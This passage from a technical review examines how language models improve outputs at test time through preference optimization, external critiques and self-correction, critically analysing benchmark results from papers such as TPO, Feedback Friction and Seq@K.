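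| HH-RLHF, average reward | The reward model that TPO optimises | −4.1 | −2.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| XSTest, accuracy | A separate classifier | 87.8% | 89.8% | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| MATH-500, accuracy | Known answers | 61.8% | 63.4% | 71.2% | 71.8% |

With two rounds, TPO did better than preference training on every measure. It also beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had put through its own, much larger preference training, on Arena-Hard (59.0%) and MATH-500 (66.4%).

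Li and colleagues stress how little compute TPO needs. They estimate about 9.3 petaFLOPs per question (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations), compared with 72,840 for the preference training in the table. But TPO uses that compute again on every question, so by these figures its total exceeds that of the one-time training after about 7,800 questions.

### Better by whose measure

Li and colleagues say TPO aligns a model's outputs with human preferences. None of these tests used human raters, and some measures in the table are better substitutes for human raters than others.

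The results on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, are the least informative because the same reward model guided the loop and scored the responses. Since TPO returns the highest-scoring of 15 responses, its average reward would rise even if the rewriting had no effect. In a more informative run, Li and colleagues guided the loop with a second reward model and scored the responses with the first, and the HH-RLHF score still rose from −4.1 to 0.1. So the gain isn't specific to one reward model, although the two may share a bias toward, say, long responses.

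AlpacaEval 2 gives a way to check for that. Because language model judges tend to prefer longer responses, the benchmark also reports a *length-controlled* win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. Two rounds of TPO raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 40.5% and the length-controlled rate from 27.8% to 33.0%. The length-controlled rate was higher than the raw rate before TPO, which suggests that the model's responses were shorter than the reference model's. It was lower after TPO, so by then they were probably longer.

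Models that had already received preference training showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's raw rate rose by 13.6 points, while its length-controlled rate rose by 2.2. For Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, the raw rate rose by 22.0 points and the length-controlled rate by 7.7. TPO's lead over preference training in the table shrinks to 0.7 points by the length-controlled measure.

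Controlling for length may understate the improvement if the untreated model's responses were too short to be useful, because some of the added length then made them better. But most of the raw gain was associated with length, and Li and colleagues report no length-controlled figure for Arena-Hard, where length may account for a similar share of the 25.6-point gain.

MATH-500 is the more independent measure because solutions are graded against an answer key, so length alone earns no credit. The gain of 9.4 points means 47 more correct answers out of 500. The largest TPO run, which produced 120 responses per question instead of 15, added only three more, or 0.6 points. The extra search raised the AlpacaEval judge's ratings much more, adding another 15.2 points to the raw win rate and 4.8 to the length-controlled rate.

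### Selection and critique

TPO could improve the output in two ways. The reward model selects the best of many responses, and the written advice changes the later ones. On MATH-500, the untreated and preference-trained models in the table gave one response per problem, while TPO had 15 to choose from. A reward model that can often tell correct solutions from incorrect ones would raise accuracy by selection alone. Li and colleagues don't report a result for picking the best of 15 independent solutions on MATH-500, so we can't tell how much of the 9.4 points came from the advice.

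The TPO paper also tests the method on a random sample of ordinary requests from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and HH-RLHF. It compares TPO's result from 15 responses with the response the reward model scored highest among 30 or 60 independent ones. GPT-4 preferred TPO's response in 65.2% of comparisons with the best of 30 and 57.5% with the best of 60. This is the paper's strongest evidence that rewriting does something selection can't. However, the win rates are not adjusted for length, and it isn't clear whether the sample was 100 requests in all or 100 from each set. With 100 in all, the margin of error on the 57.5% would be about ten percentage points either way.

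Li and colleagues also test whether seeing the rejected response matters. In their revision baseline, the model criticises and rewrites the best response so far without seeing a worse one. On the Llama model without preference training, this also raised the reward in each round, but TPO scored higher from the second round on. On models that had already had preference training, revision added little, while TPO still helped. Comparing a good response with a bad one therefore seems to produce better advice than looking at a good response alone. However, Li and colleagues report this only in reward-model scores, and they have no run in which the model rewrites without a critique.

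Two other papers suggest how such a run might turn out. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tested repeated revision of maths solutions with and without a separate critique stage. In most settings the critique helped beyond the effect of the extra text, but some of the gains were small. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, went from 44.9% to 47.2% on a set of olympiad problems. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) used no written advice and let the model build only on earlier solutions that scored above a reward threshold. This beat picking the best of independent solutions on MATH-500, so beating independent sampling is not enough to show that a critique was responsible.

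The advice can also make responses worse. When Li and colleagues tried TPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, the average reward of its new responses fell with each round. They conclude that a model must be good at following instructions for TPO to help. Their experiment doesn't show whether the small model wrote bad advice or followed good advice badly. Users wouldn't necessarily get lower-scoring responses, because the software can still return the best of the first five, but the later rounds would then use extra compute without improving the result.

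### Later variants and replications

Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, argue that TPO misses the strengths of other responses because it revises only one at a time. In their method, TSAN, the model writes an analysis of the merits of each of the four highest-scoring responses and combines their strengths in a new response. That response then goes through a cycle of critique and rewriting like TPO's. The name refers to a language model's attention heads, which use numbers to weigh earlier text. TSAN imitates this weighing with written remarks.

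Mo and colleagues also ran TPO on a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-70B-SFT and on gpt-oss 20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They tested only TSAN on Qwen-3-Plus, a commercial model. All the runs below had five rounds.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, compressed | 4.9% | 3.0% | 22.0% |
| with TPO | 22.2% | 18.3% | 32.0% |
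| with TSAN | 17.1% | 18.6% | 28.2% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 70.3% | 61.6% | 96.0% |
| with TPO | 72.7% | 63.9% | 95.0% |
| with TSAN | 75.9% | 67.9% | 97.6% |
| Qwen-3-Plus | 68.4% | 65.1% | 90.0% |
| with TSAN | 71.7% | 57.6% | 90.8% |

TPO also improves the Llama model's scores, and this time most of the AlpacaEval gain remains after controlling for length. But the starting scores are strangely low. The compressed model starts at 22.0% on MATH-500, whereas Li and colleagues measured 61.8% for the uncompressed model, and compression alone would not normally cause such a large drop. Something else in the setup probably differed, so part of TPO's gain may have come from repairing a fault that the original model did not have.

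With TPO, gpt-oss 20B, a much stronger model, gained only about two points on AlpacaEval by either measure and got five more maths problems wrong. Its average reward on HH-RLHF also fell, from 1.63 to 1.44. This drop should hardly be possible if the same reward model picks the final response and grades it, so this replication may not match the original procedure.

The result for Qwen-3-Plus shows most clearly how raw win rates can mislead when response length isn't controlled for. TSAN raised the model's raw win rate by 3.3 points but lowered its length-controlled win rate by 7.5 points.

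Mo and colleagues also report that TSAN steadily raised the reward of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that had failed with TPO. They think comparing several concrete responses is easier for a small model than interpreting an abstract critique of its own work.

But TPO doesn't always fail on that model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran TPO on it as a baseline for their own method in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*. In one task, the model translated Chinese literary paragraphs into three languages. A reward model trained on one automatic translation metric's judgments guided the loop, and a different metric scored the results out of 100.

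| Method | English | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| Best of 60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO, 4 rounds | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |

In Russian and German, the translation that the reward model scored highest out of 60 was worse than a single translation with no selection. Choosing from many candidates with a flawed reward model can pick out the texts it most overrates. TPO produced far fewer candidates and did better than pure selection in both languages, although it still made the German translations slightly worse than the model's first attempt. This is some evidence that rewriting adds something beyond selection, but doesn't fully protect against a reward model's mistakes.

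TPO takes considerably longer than ordinary generation. On Wang and colleagues' hardware, with a library that speeds up generation removed, an ordinary long response took 8 seconds and a TPO response with two rounds took 90 seconds.

On a set of basic Python problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, TPO solved 48% after four rounds, and the later rounds added little. Wang and colleagues' own method solved 61%. It treats each newly passed test as a subgoal, saves that progress, and builds the next attempts on it, so the model never has to improve a whole program from a general comparison between two attempts.

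## Acting on criticism from a better-informed critic

The advice in test-time preference optimization is partly guesswork, so a loop may stall because the advice is bad or because the model uses good advice poorly. Researchers can tell these causes apart by giving the critic the correct answer. The critique should then be about as good as possible, and the remaining errors show how much of it the model failed to use.

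### Ten rounds with the answer key

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, ran this experiment on three of Meta's Llama models and on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a critic writes feedback and the solver tries again. Its prompt includes all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The loop ends at the first correct answer or after ten rounds.

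In one example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and loses two more on Wednesday. The solver correctly computed 58 − 23 = 35 but then subtracted the last two from 58, getting 56. The critic pointed out that the second subtraction should start from 35, and the solver then reached 33.

The researchers compared three grades of feedback. For the lowest, the solver was told only that its answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the solver critiqued its own answer after seeing the correct one. (This isn't self-feedback in the sense used here, because the correct answer is added information.) For the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique with the same information. The critic also saw a full worked solution where the dataset had one. It was instructed to identify the faulty step without revealing the answer, and the software replaced any answer it did reveal with "[masked]".

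A program can check nearly all the answers in the nine tasks. The tasks are competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and the graduate-level science set GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in both ordinary base 10 and base 16, which uses sixteen different digits instead of ten.

Detailed critiques helped a great deal. With the best feedback, Llama 4 Maverick, the strongest of the Llama models, reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA. Those scores were 26.7 and 10.6 percentage points higher than when it was told only that it was wrong.

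Each GPQA question has four options, so a solver that eliminated every rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt at the latest. Yet after ten rounds of being told when its answer was wrong, Maverick had reached only about 86%. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Even 96.5% is below the 100% a solver could score by ignoring the critiques and trying each option in turn. The multiple-choice results therefore show that models often fail to use the verdict, but they are weaker evidence of how well models understand an explanation.

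### How far short the models fell

Jiang and colleagues compare each result with a *target accuracy*, which is what an ideal solver would reach if it used all the feedback it received. They define it in words and give no formula, but their account suggests this calculation:

*T* = *A* + *r*(1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the accuracy after the last round, and *r* is the share of remaining errors where the feedback was sound but the solver failed to apply it. If a model has solved 80% of the questions and 60% of its remaining errors are of this kind, its target is 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 92%, and it has fallen 12 points short. Questions on which the critic gave bad advice lower the target, so they don't count against the solver.

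Every model stayed below its target on AIME and GPQA. Even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short on AIME 2024, or roughly five to seven of its 30 problems, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, or between six and sixteen of its 198 questions. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

To find *r*, the researchers had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, read the exchanges behind the remaining errors and sort the errors by cause. They call the failure to apply sound feedback "feedback resistance".

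| Task | Worked solution given to critic | Resistance, Claude 3.7 | Resistance, Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | Yes | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | No | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | No | 64.6% | 62.8% |

On TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, where the critic had the correct answer but no solution, faulty feedback caused between 25% and 31% of the remaining errors. In one law question, the critic had the correct option, but its feedback supported a rule that implied a different answer.

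Two human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time on a sample of errors. But some of the percentages are based on very few cases. The 85.7% for GPQA, for example, is what six questions out of seven would give.

### Resistance or inability

The word "resistance" suggests a model that could use the feedback and doesn't. Some of the evidence fits that description. In one geometry problem, the solver had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. It assumed that the favourable region was a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The critic explained that the boundary of the region runs at a slant. Asked whether it had updated its understanding, the model said yes and repeated the point about slanted lines. It then described the same kind of region as before and answered 1/4 again. (The line halfway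 between the centre and a corner cuts that quarter of the rectangle into two equal parts, so the answer is 1/2.)

When the researchers asked solvers "Do you understand this feedback?", more than 95% of the replies were yes. These replies are weak evidence of understanding, since a model trained to be agreeable may answer yes to almost any such question, so a developer can't find out whether a critique has worked by asking the model.

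Other cases look more like inability. In the base-16 multiplication task, no model scored above 20% in ten rounds, even though the feedback included the intermediate products and left out only the final addition. A model that still fails has probably accepted the method but made mistakes in unfamiliar arithmetic. O4-mini's instructions included a category for problems too complicated for the model, but the published results have only three categories and don't show how such cases were classified.

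The paper's example of resistance is also doubtful. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, and it chose wheat. The critic wrote a long reply telling it to identify the cereal first targeted for higher yields, but gave no fact that would rule out wheat. Scout chose wheat again. It should have dropped an answer already marked wrong, but the critique gave it little other information. Histories of the Green Revolution commonly begin with wheat in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong.

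### Causes the researchers tested

Jiang and colleagues looked for properties of the questions that might explain the failures, and ruled out three. Models were no more resistant to feedback on familiar subjects, as measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages. Longer calculations didn't increase resistance either. Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, although it started lower. The failures also weren't concentrated on the same questions across models. After all the feedback, 29 GPQA questions remained unsolved by at least one of the three Llama models, but only two remained unsolved by all three.

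Confidence gave a mixed result. The researchers first measured it by the average probability that the model assigned to each token of its answer, and this predicted improvement poorly. They then used *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question many times. They drew 50 answers, grouped those with the same final result, and calculated

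*H* = −Σ *P*(*C*ᵢ) log *P*(*C*ᵢ)

where *P*(*C*ᵢ) is the probability of group *i*. If all 50 answers agree, *H* is 0. If two answers are equally likely, it is log 2, or about 0.69. At low entropy, feedback fixed almost none of the initial errors. At high entropy, it fixed between 40% and 80% of them.

So models are harder to correct when they answer consistently, but this explanation is partly circular because the researchers drew the 50 answers with the feedback in the prompt. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading the critique is already showing the resistance that low entropy is supposed to predict.

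They also tried to break the pattern by making the sampling more random in each round, which barely helped. They had more success when they had the model write 25 answers, discarded those it had already given, and chose one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on all four tasks tested, though not to the target. Much of that gain requires no understanding of the critique, because the software excludes earlier answers, which the solver had failed to do.

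### Thirteen models in both roles

Feedback Friction used one strong critic, so it can't show how much the results depend on who writes the critique. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* varies both the student, which solves the task, and the teacher, which criticises the student's answers. It tests 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with between 1 billion and 120 billion parameters, using each in both roles, which gives 169 pairs per task. None of the models had special training in using feedback.

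The four tasks were olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), puzzles about unfamiliar languages (BBEH Linguini) and ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Each student had ten attempts, and the table shows the average share of problems solved by the tenth.

| Task | Retry without a critique | Critique from the same model | Critique from the best teacher |
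|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| BBEH Linguini | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Retrying alone raised students' accuracy on Omni-MATH by about 20 points, from a starting level of about 24%. Using their own critiques added less than 5 points more, while using the best teacher's critiques added nearly 17. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of a teacher, because it selects the most successful of the 13 teachers for each student after the fact. But the lead over self-feedback is about 12 points on 512 problems, and luck is unlikely to explain most of that.

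The self-feedback column needs more cautious reading. According to the paper's text, self-feedback lowered final accuracy on Linguini by 1.2 points, but the table shows a rise of 0.6 points, and the results for individual students agree with the table. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, the critic also saw a report on how the attempt had failed, such as the first failed test. Students who retried without feedback did not see this report, so the gains there reflect both the model's own judgement and outside information.

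The ARC-AGI-1 figure is also questionable because one model's scores differed between the runs before any student had received feedback. Gemma4-31B, one of Google's open models, solved about 53% of the puzzles at the first attempt in the self-feedback run but only about 11% in the retry run. These rates should match, so something besides the feedback must have differed between the runs. This model alone accounts for about 4 of the 8.7 points that self-feedback appears to add.

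That leaves Omni-MATH and Linguini as the fair tests of self-feedback, with average gains of 4.7 and 0.6 points. On Omni-MATH, six students did better with their own critiques than with plain retries, six did worse and one did the same. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.4% to 62.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5%. The next section discusses why a model's own criticism often adds little.

Depending on the task, the second attempt, which followed the first critique, produced between 30.5% and 58.1% of the total gain over ten attempts, and the first five attempts produced 71% to 87%. The researchers note that a large early gain can also mean that the student merely corrected the format of its answer.

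### Whether the student or the teacher matters more

The researchers conclude that improvement depends more on the student than on the teacher. The choice of student alone predicts between 80% and 96% of the variation in gain across the pairs, depending on the task, compared with between 1% and 13% for the choice of teacher.

This supports Jiang and colleagues' view that the weak point is the use of feedback, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. The gain includes whatever a student would have achieved by retrying without a critique. On Omni-MATH, the average gain over all pairs was 28.3 points, compared with 20.7 for retrying alone. Across the four tasks, retrying accounts for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the average gain. Comparing how much each student gained beyond retrying would measure the use of feedback more directly.

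The student's share also depends on the range of models tested. On ARC-AGI-1, where that share was highest, the three Llama models and the smallest Qwen gained less than 8 points even with their best teachers. The choice of teacher can't make much difference to students that can hardly do the task.

Even after developers have chosen a model, its accuracy depends on which critic, or teacher, gives it feedback. A student's final accuracy differed by an average of 16 points between its best and worst teachers on Omni-MATH and Codeforces, and by 9 points on ARC-AGI-1. The best solver was often not the best teacher, and in about 30% to 41% of comparisons, the model that solved fewer problems at its first attempt gave the more useful feedback. Gemma4-26B was the best teacher for ten of the 13 students on Omni-MATH, although it solved only about 24% of the problems at its first attempt. GPT-OSS-120B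 solved more than half but was not the best teacher for any student.

A model that starts out stronger can still make worse use of feedback. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B began at 68% and Gemma4-31B at 58%. After ten attempts with feedback, Gemma had reached 91% and GPT-OSS about 81%, averaged over all teachers.

In the main comparison, the teachers did not have the answers. A separate test with four Gemma models measured the effect of adding an answer key. It raised final accuracy from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI-1, and the gain on Omni-MATH was also small. Privileged information therefore seems to help most when the teacher couldn't have worked out the error without it. Some of the Linguini gain could come from teachers giving the answer away, but a language model that checked the critiques found such leaks in at most 5% of them.

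### When "failed" is enough

*Seq@K* brings in newer models and compares kinds of feedback over five attempts. Two of its benchmarks, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, ask for a simple Python function and then a harder one that builds on it. A model gets five independent attempts, or five successive attempts in which it sees its earlier code. In the successive runs, the feedback either reports only that the code failed or shows up to two failed tests with the expected and actual outputs. These are the results for 40 HumanEval Pro tasks, averaged over three runs:

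| Model | Independent attempts | Told only "failed" | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 gained 26 points from the bare verdict, and 17 on MBPP Pro. DeepSeek and Qwen gained almost nothing on either. The researchers attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out why a program might have failed when given only a verdict. But the successive runs also include the model's earlier code, and the experiment has no condition that provides this code without a verdict. Some of Sonnet's gain may therefore come from having its earlier attempts available.

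The models scored nearly the same at first but ended more than 50 points apart after seeing the failed tests. One task shows how that can happen, though its wording was defective. The tests called a function named "any_account_below_zero", which the instructions never mentioned, so the models could learn the name only from the feedback. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen resubmitted its old code twice. On the fourth attempt it noted the mismatch, called it a copying error in the problem, and kept the old name. Like Llama 4 Scout with its slanted lines, it could describe the correction but didn't make it. The researchers excluded this task and others like it from the scores in the table.

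Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, none of them in coding, the gain from extra independent attempts had almost no correlation with the gain from feedback (−0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.31). A developer who chooses a model by how often it succeeds in five independent tries may therefore choose the wrong one for a loop with a critic.

### Critics that know the rubric

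A verdict helps only if the model can work out what went wrong, which it often can't when its answer has to meet many specific requirements it hasn't seen. One benchmark in *Seq@K*, CLBench DKR, tests reasoning with specialist knowledge and grades each answer against a detailed rubric. The researchers tested five models on 30 tasks each and counted how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later one.

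| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| "Failed" | 34.4% |
| Critique written without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Critique written with the rubric | 73.8% |

A critique written without the rubric helped no more than another try. Its writer could comment on clarity or accuracy but had to guess what the grader was checking. In one task, the assistant is a strength coach for women, and a player on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The rubric requires the coach to refuse and to say explicitly that the user's gender is the reason. A sensible critic without the rubric would probably accept a refusal that mentioned the men's team instead.

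Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 critiqued their own work with the rubric. They repaired 77.1% and 76.1% of the failed requirements, slightly more than the three models that received critiques from GPT-5.2. So the rubric seems to have mattered more than having a second model as the critic. But for some models, the critics with and without the rubric also differed in style, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the rubric's effect.

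Models didn't always meet a requirement even when they knew it. In the netball task, DeepSeek V4 Pro received critiques informed by the rubric and reworded its refusal in every attempt, but never stated the reason the rubric required. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled 842 revisions across four benchmarks and judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% none. A second model assigned the same category in 80% of the cases it checked.

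When models revise their work, they can also fail requirements they had already met. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast script, a task with 18 requirements, and its first attempt failed four of them. The second attempt fixed requirement 4, but the third failed it again. The fourth failed only requirement 4, and the fifth fixed that but failed requirement 11, which the previous two attempts had met. This helps explain why models repaired about three-quarters of the failed requirements on DKR but fully completed only 27% to 50% of the tasks.

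A user is also a better-informed critic, at least about what they wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without user feedback. It uses 2,000 synthetic cases, made by corrupting responses in four ways, and 1,000 more natural ones. In the natural cases, feedback raised the share of issues a large model resolved from 70% to 89%, and a small model's share from 26% to 53%.

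With feedback, the large model resolved 19 of every 30 issues it had missed without it (63%), while the small model resolved 27 of every 74 (36%). By this measure, the large model used the feedback better, which fits the coding results better than the researchers' conclusion that small models benefit more. Small models do gain more in percentage points, but they also have more left to fix.

### What stopping at the right answer adds

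All the repeated-attempt experiments in this section stop when the solver gets the answer right. This saves computation, but it gives the solver information it wouldn't normally have, because a request for another attempt always means the last one was wrong. Even the retry condition in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* gives the student this information, since the student is told to revise only after a wrong answer.

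Stopping also protects correct answers. Suppose a model starts with 40% of its answers right, and each round of revision repairs 30% of the wrong answers but would spoil 20% of the right ones. If every answer goes through every round, accuracy after *k* rounds is

*A*ₖ = 0.8 *A*ₖ₋₁ + 0.3 (1 − *A*ₖ₋₁)

which levels off at 60%. If the loop stops at each right answer, nothing can spoil it, and accuracy becomes

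*A*ₖ = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7ᵏ

which reaches 97.6% after nine revisions. The model and its habits are the same in both cases. The extra 38 points come from an outside check that knows when to stop.

The rule applies to every condition in a comparison, so a difference between two kinds of feedback can still be real. But it favours critics that object to every answer, because it gives them only wrong answers to review. Without an answer key, such a critic would also prompt the solver to change answers that were already correct.

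The rule strengthens the main finding of Feedback Friction, because Jiang and colleagues' solvers could only gain from round to round and still fell short of the target. Whether the accuracy figures would be the same in practice depends on the setting. A coding agent with reliable tests can stop when they pass, but someone with an unsolved maths problem has no such signal.

### Where newer models have moved on

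The best systems now outperform Claude 3.7 and the Llama models, and some of the tasks used to test them have become too easy. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, the small open model gpt-oss 20B started at 96% on MATH-500, which left few errors for a critic to correct.

Strong models now make almost full use of feedback when it names a specific fault that they know how to fix, so the broader claim that models level off well below the ceiling even with excellent feedback also needs narrowing. *Seq@K* tested seven models on AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions. They solved between 50% and 83% of the tasks in five independent attempts. When they saw the grader's verdict on each requirement, all seven reached at least 93%, and four solved everything. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash reached 98% on MBPP Pro when they saw the failed tests. However, the AdvancedIF comparison has only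 30 tasks, and on both benchmarks the feedback reveals part of what is being graded.

Even with feedback, language models still fail most tasks that require long answers meeting many requirements. On ResearchRubrics, which grades research reports, the three models tested completed between 7% and 27% of the tasks after five attempts with feedback. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, only labelled other models' revisions, so the study did not test how it responds to criticism.

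## Criticising one's own work without outside information

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model reviews its own work without tests, a rubric or an answer key, so it has only the knowledge that produced the work. This is simple to set up because it needs only more calls to the same model, but it is hard to do well. The model has to notice an error, identify it and fix it, while leaving correct work alone. In the 13-model comparison in the previous section, retrying with its own critique often helped a model little more than a plain retry.

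### Knowing that an answer is bad and saying why

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to write critiques to help people check a model's work. In the main task, a model summarised one aspect of a passage. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique identified the setting as a video game because the passage ended by thanking "Minecraft Steve". Human reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone.

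The same models also learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had flaws. Saunders and colleagues compared this ability with critique writing by using each to choose the better of two answers. The first method used the model's yes-or-no judgement to choose. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person rated how serious the alleged flaw was, and the answer with the less serious flaw won. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect faults that it doesn't describe in its critiques.

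On summaries, the yes-or-no judgement picked better answers than the critiques did, and the difference stayed about the same as the models grew. It also did better on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. Each method had a slight unfair advantage. A person, or a program for the puzzles, threw out invalid critiques, so the model could raise doubtful objections without penalty. The yes-or-no judgement could use clues that aren't reasons. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for example, that the model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to have flaws. Its judgements of summaries may therefore have rested partly on hunches that couldn't be turned into useful critiques.

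They also tested whether critiques helped the model improve its own answers. Rewrites based on a critique beat rewrites made without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Having the model produce eight rewrites without critiques and choose the best worked at least as well. Small models barely improved with either method.

### Accuracy after self-correction

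After *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* appeared in 2023, many researchers expected models to correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this without an answer key in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt. It could do this twice and had to decide whether to change its answer. For comparison, they ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with an answer key that stopped the loop at the first right answer.

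| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds | With an answer key to stop the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 62.0% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama 2 70B, common-sense questions | 64.0% | 36.5% | – |

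The whole improvement came from the answer key. Without it, every model in the table got worse, although GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's loss on the common-sense questions amounts to four answers. GPT-3.5's score fell sharply on those questions because they are multiple-choice, the wrong options often look relevant, and a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. On maths, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

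The wording of the prompt affected how much accuracy fell. After one round, Llama 2's maths accuracy was 43.5% when it was told to report any serious problems and 58.0% when it was only asked to verify its answer. Both were below its starting accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also compared self-criticism with other ways to use the same number of calls. Three copies of a model debating their answers over several rounds reached 83.0% on the maths problems with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Some of the gains in *Self-Refine* came from a weak first prompt. On a task that involves writing a sentence that contains a list of given words, Self-Refine's loop had raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% in one of the reported runs. Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt and got 81.8% before any revision. The loop then lowered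 the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey of work up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. Self-correction could work on tasks where checking is exceptionally easy, when a tool or a search supplied reliable feedback, or after training on a large set of corrections, often more than 100,000. They identify producing the feedback as the bottleneck, since models could usually revise well when the feedback was reliable. The later experiments with answer keys in *Feedback Friction* suggest that models revise a little less well than the survey implies, though the models tested still improved a great deal with good critiques.

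### The arithmetic of changing answers

Self-correction can lower accuracy even if a model rarely spoils a right answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, explain why with a simple identity:

*A*₂ = *A*₁ × *k* + (1 − *A*₁) × *f*

*A*₁ is the model's accuracy before self-correction, and *A*₂ is its accuracy afterwards. The model keeps a share *k* of its right answers and fixes a share *f* of its wrong ones. Suppose *A*₁ is 70%, *k* is 95% and *f* is 10%. Then *A*₂ is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 69.5%. Accuracy falls slightly because the model spoils 3.5 of every 100 answers and fixes only 3.

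To break even, the model has to repair as many answers as it spoils, so *f* must equal *A*₁(1 − *k*)/(1 − *A*₁). This gets harder as the model gets better, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

| Accuracy before | Wrong answers to fix if it keeps 95% of right ones | Wrong answers to fix if it keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 70% | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
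| 95% | 95% | 19% |

Yang and colleagues' results on school maths fit this pattern. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6% accuracy, kept 96.8% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones. It needed to fix about 47% to break even, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%. Llama 3 8B kept only 91.7% of its right answers, but because it started at 71.0%, it needed to fix only about 20% of its wrong ones. It fixed 44.9%, and its accuracy rose to 78.1%.

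The main test in Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3 the question again without requesting a critique. It also had no repeated-attempt baseline, so some of the repairs may have come from just trying again. The repairs therefore don't prove that Llama 3 is good at criticism.

A prompt can make a model fix more of its errors or keep more of its right answers, but it seldom does both. Yang and colleagues tried one prompt that urged Llama 3 8B to trust its answer and another that urged it to look for errors. On school maths, the critical prompt raised the share of errors fixed from 44.9% to 47.9% but lowered the share of right answers kept from 91.7% to 77.7%. By their formula, that gives an accuracy of about 69%, turning a seven-point gain into a two-point loss. Similarly, when more of the worked examples in the prompt showed a model standing by a right answer, Llama 3 kept more right answers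 but fixed fewer errors.

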